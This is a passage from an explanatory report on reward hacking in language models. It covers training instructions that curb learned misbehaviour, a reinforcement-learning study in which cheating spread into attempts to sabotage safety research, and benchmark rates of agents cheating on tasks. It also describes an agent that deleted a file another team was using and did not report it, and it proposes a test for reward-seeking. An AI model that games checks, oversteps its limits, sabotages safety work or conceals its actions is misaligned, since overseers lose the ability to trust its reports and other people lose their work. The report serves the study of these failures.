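Instructions generally worked better if they had already produced the bad behaviour before training. The correlation between the two was 0.57 for cheating by a model called Mixtral, 0.57 for agreeing with wrong answers, 0.69 for abuse and 0.90 for the restaurant reviews. A plausible reason is that when an instruction already produces the behaviour, the model has less left to learn from training. If a model gives a cheating answer a probability of 1%, its loss on that answer is 4.6, but if an instruction has already raised the probability to 50%, the loss is only 0.69. This can't be the whole explanation, because none of the instructions made Qwen 2 cheat before training, and some of them still worked well on it.

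The method is also sensitive to wording. In the maths experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. The two instructions mean nearly the same thing to a person, so researchers can't yet predict from the meaning alone which description a model will learn. In early tests with cheating and abuse, the protection seemed to weaken as training went on. Two of the six models also became more willing to misbehave when explicitly asked to, as one might expect if they had learned to do as they are told.

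These experiments used example answers, but in November 2025 Anthropic reported a study of reinforcement learning. It gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained the model in some of the coding environments that Anthropic uses for real models. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety research. This emergent misalignment came from rewards for the model's own actions instead of from harmful examples. Further safety training with ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but some of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

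The model still learned to cheat when Anthropic told it during training that cheating was acceptable, but most of the wider bad behaviour did not appear. The reward and the cheating were much the same with and without this permission. Cheating may teach a model that it is the sort of system that breaks rules, but only when the cheating goes against its instructions. The result suggests that rewards alone don't determine what a model learns. Developers who can't find every faulty test can instead change the instructions to match what the tests reward.

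### Cheating rates and motives

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations.

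These rates measure behaviour and are weak evidence of motive. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. An agent that aimed at reward might do that if it expected to be scored on the space it freed. So might an agent with a habit of taking the quickest route, or one that failed to check who was using the file.

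Low cheating rates are ambiguous too. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could come from an agent that aims to do the task properly, or from one that aims to be deployed and suspects it is being tested. Whatever the explanation, the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% matters a great deal to anyone choosing an agent to work on shared files.

What a model writes while it works is not conclusive evidence of its goal either. A model that writes "this should get a high reward" might be seeking reward for its own sake, seeking it as a means to something else, or using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. It may also be repeating how people write about AI.

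A better test would change what the agent believes its grader rewards, since OpenAI defines reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on this belief. Researchers could give an agent the same programming task twice, leading it to believe once that the grader rewards short code and once that it rewards long code. The user's request would not mention length. An agent that aims at correct code should write much the same program both times, while one that aims at reward should change its program to suit the grader. Like moving the coin, this test separates two things that usually go together in training: here, doing what the user wants and doing what the grader rewards.
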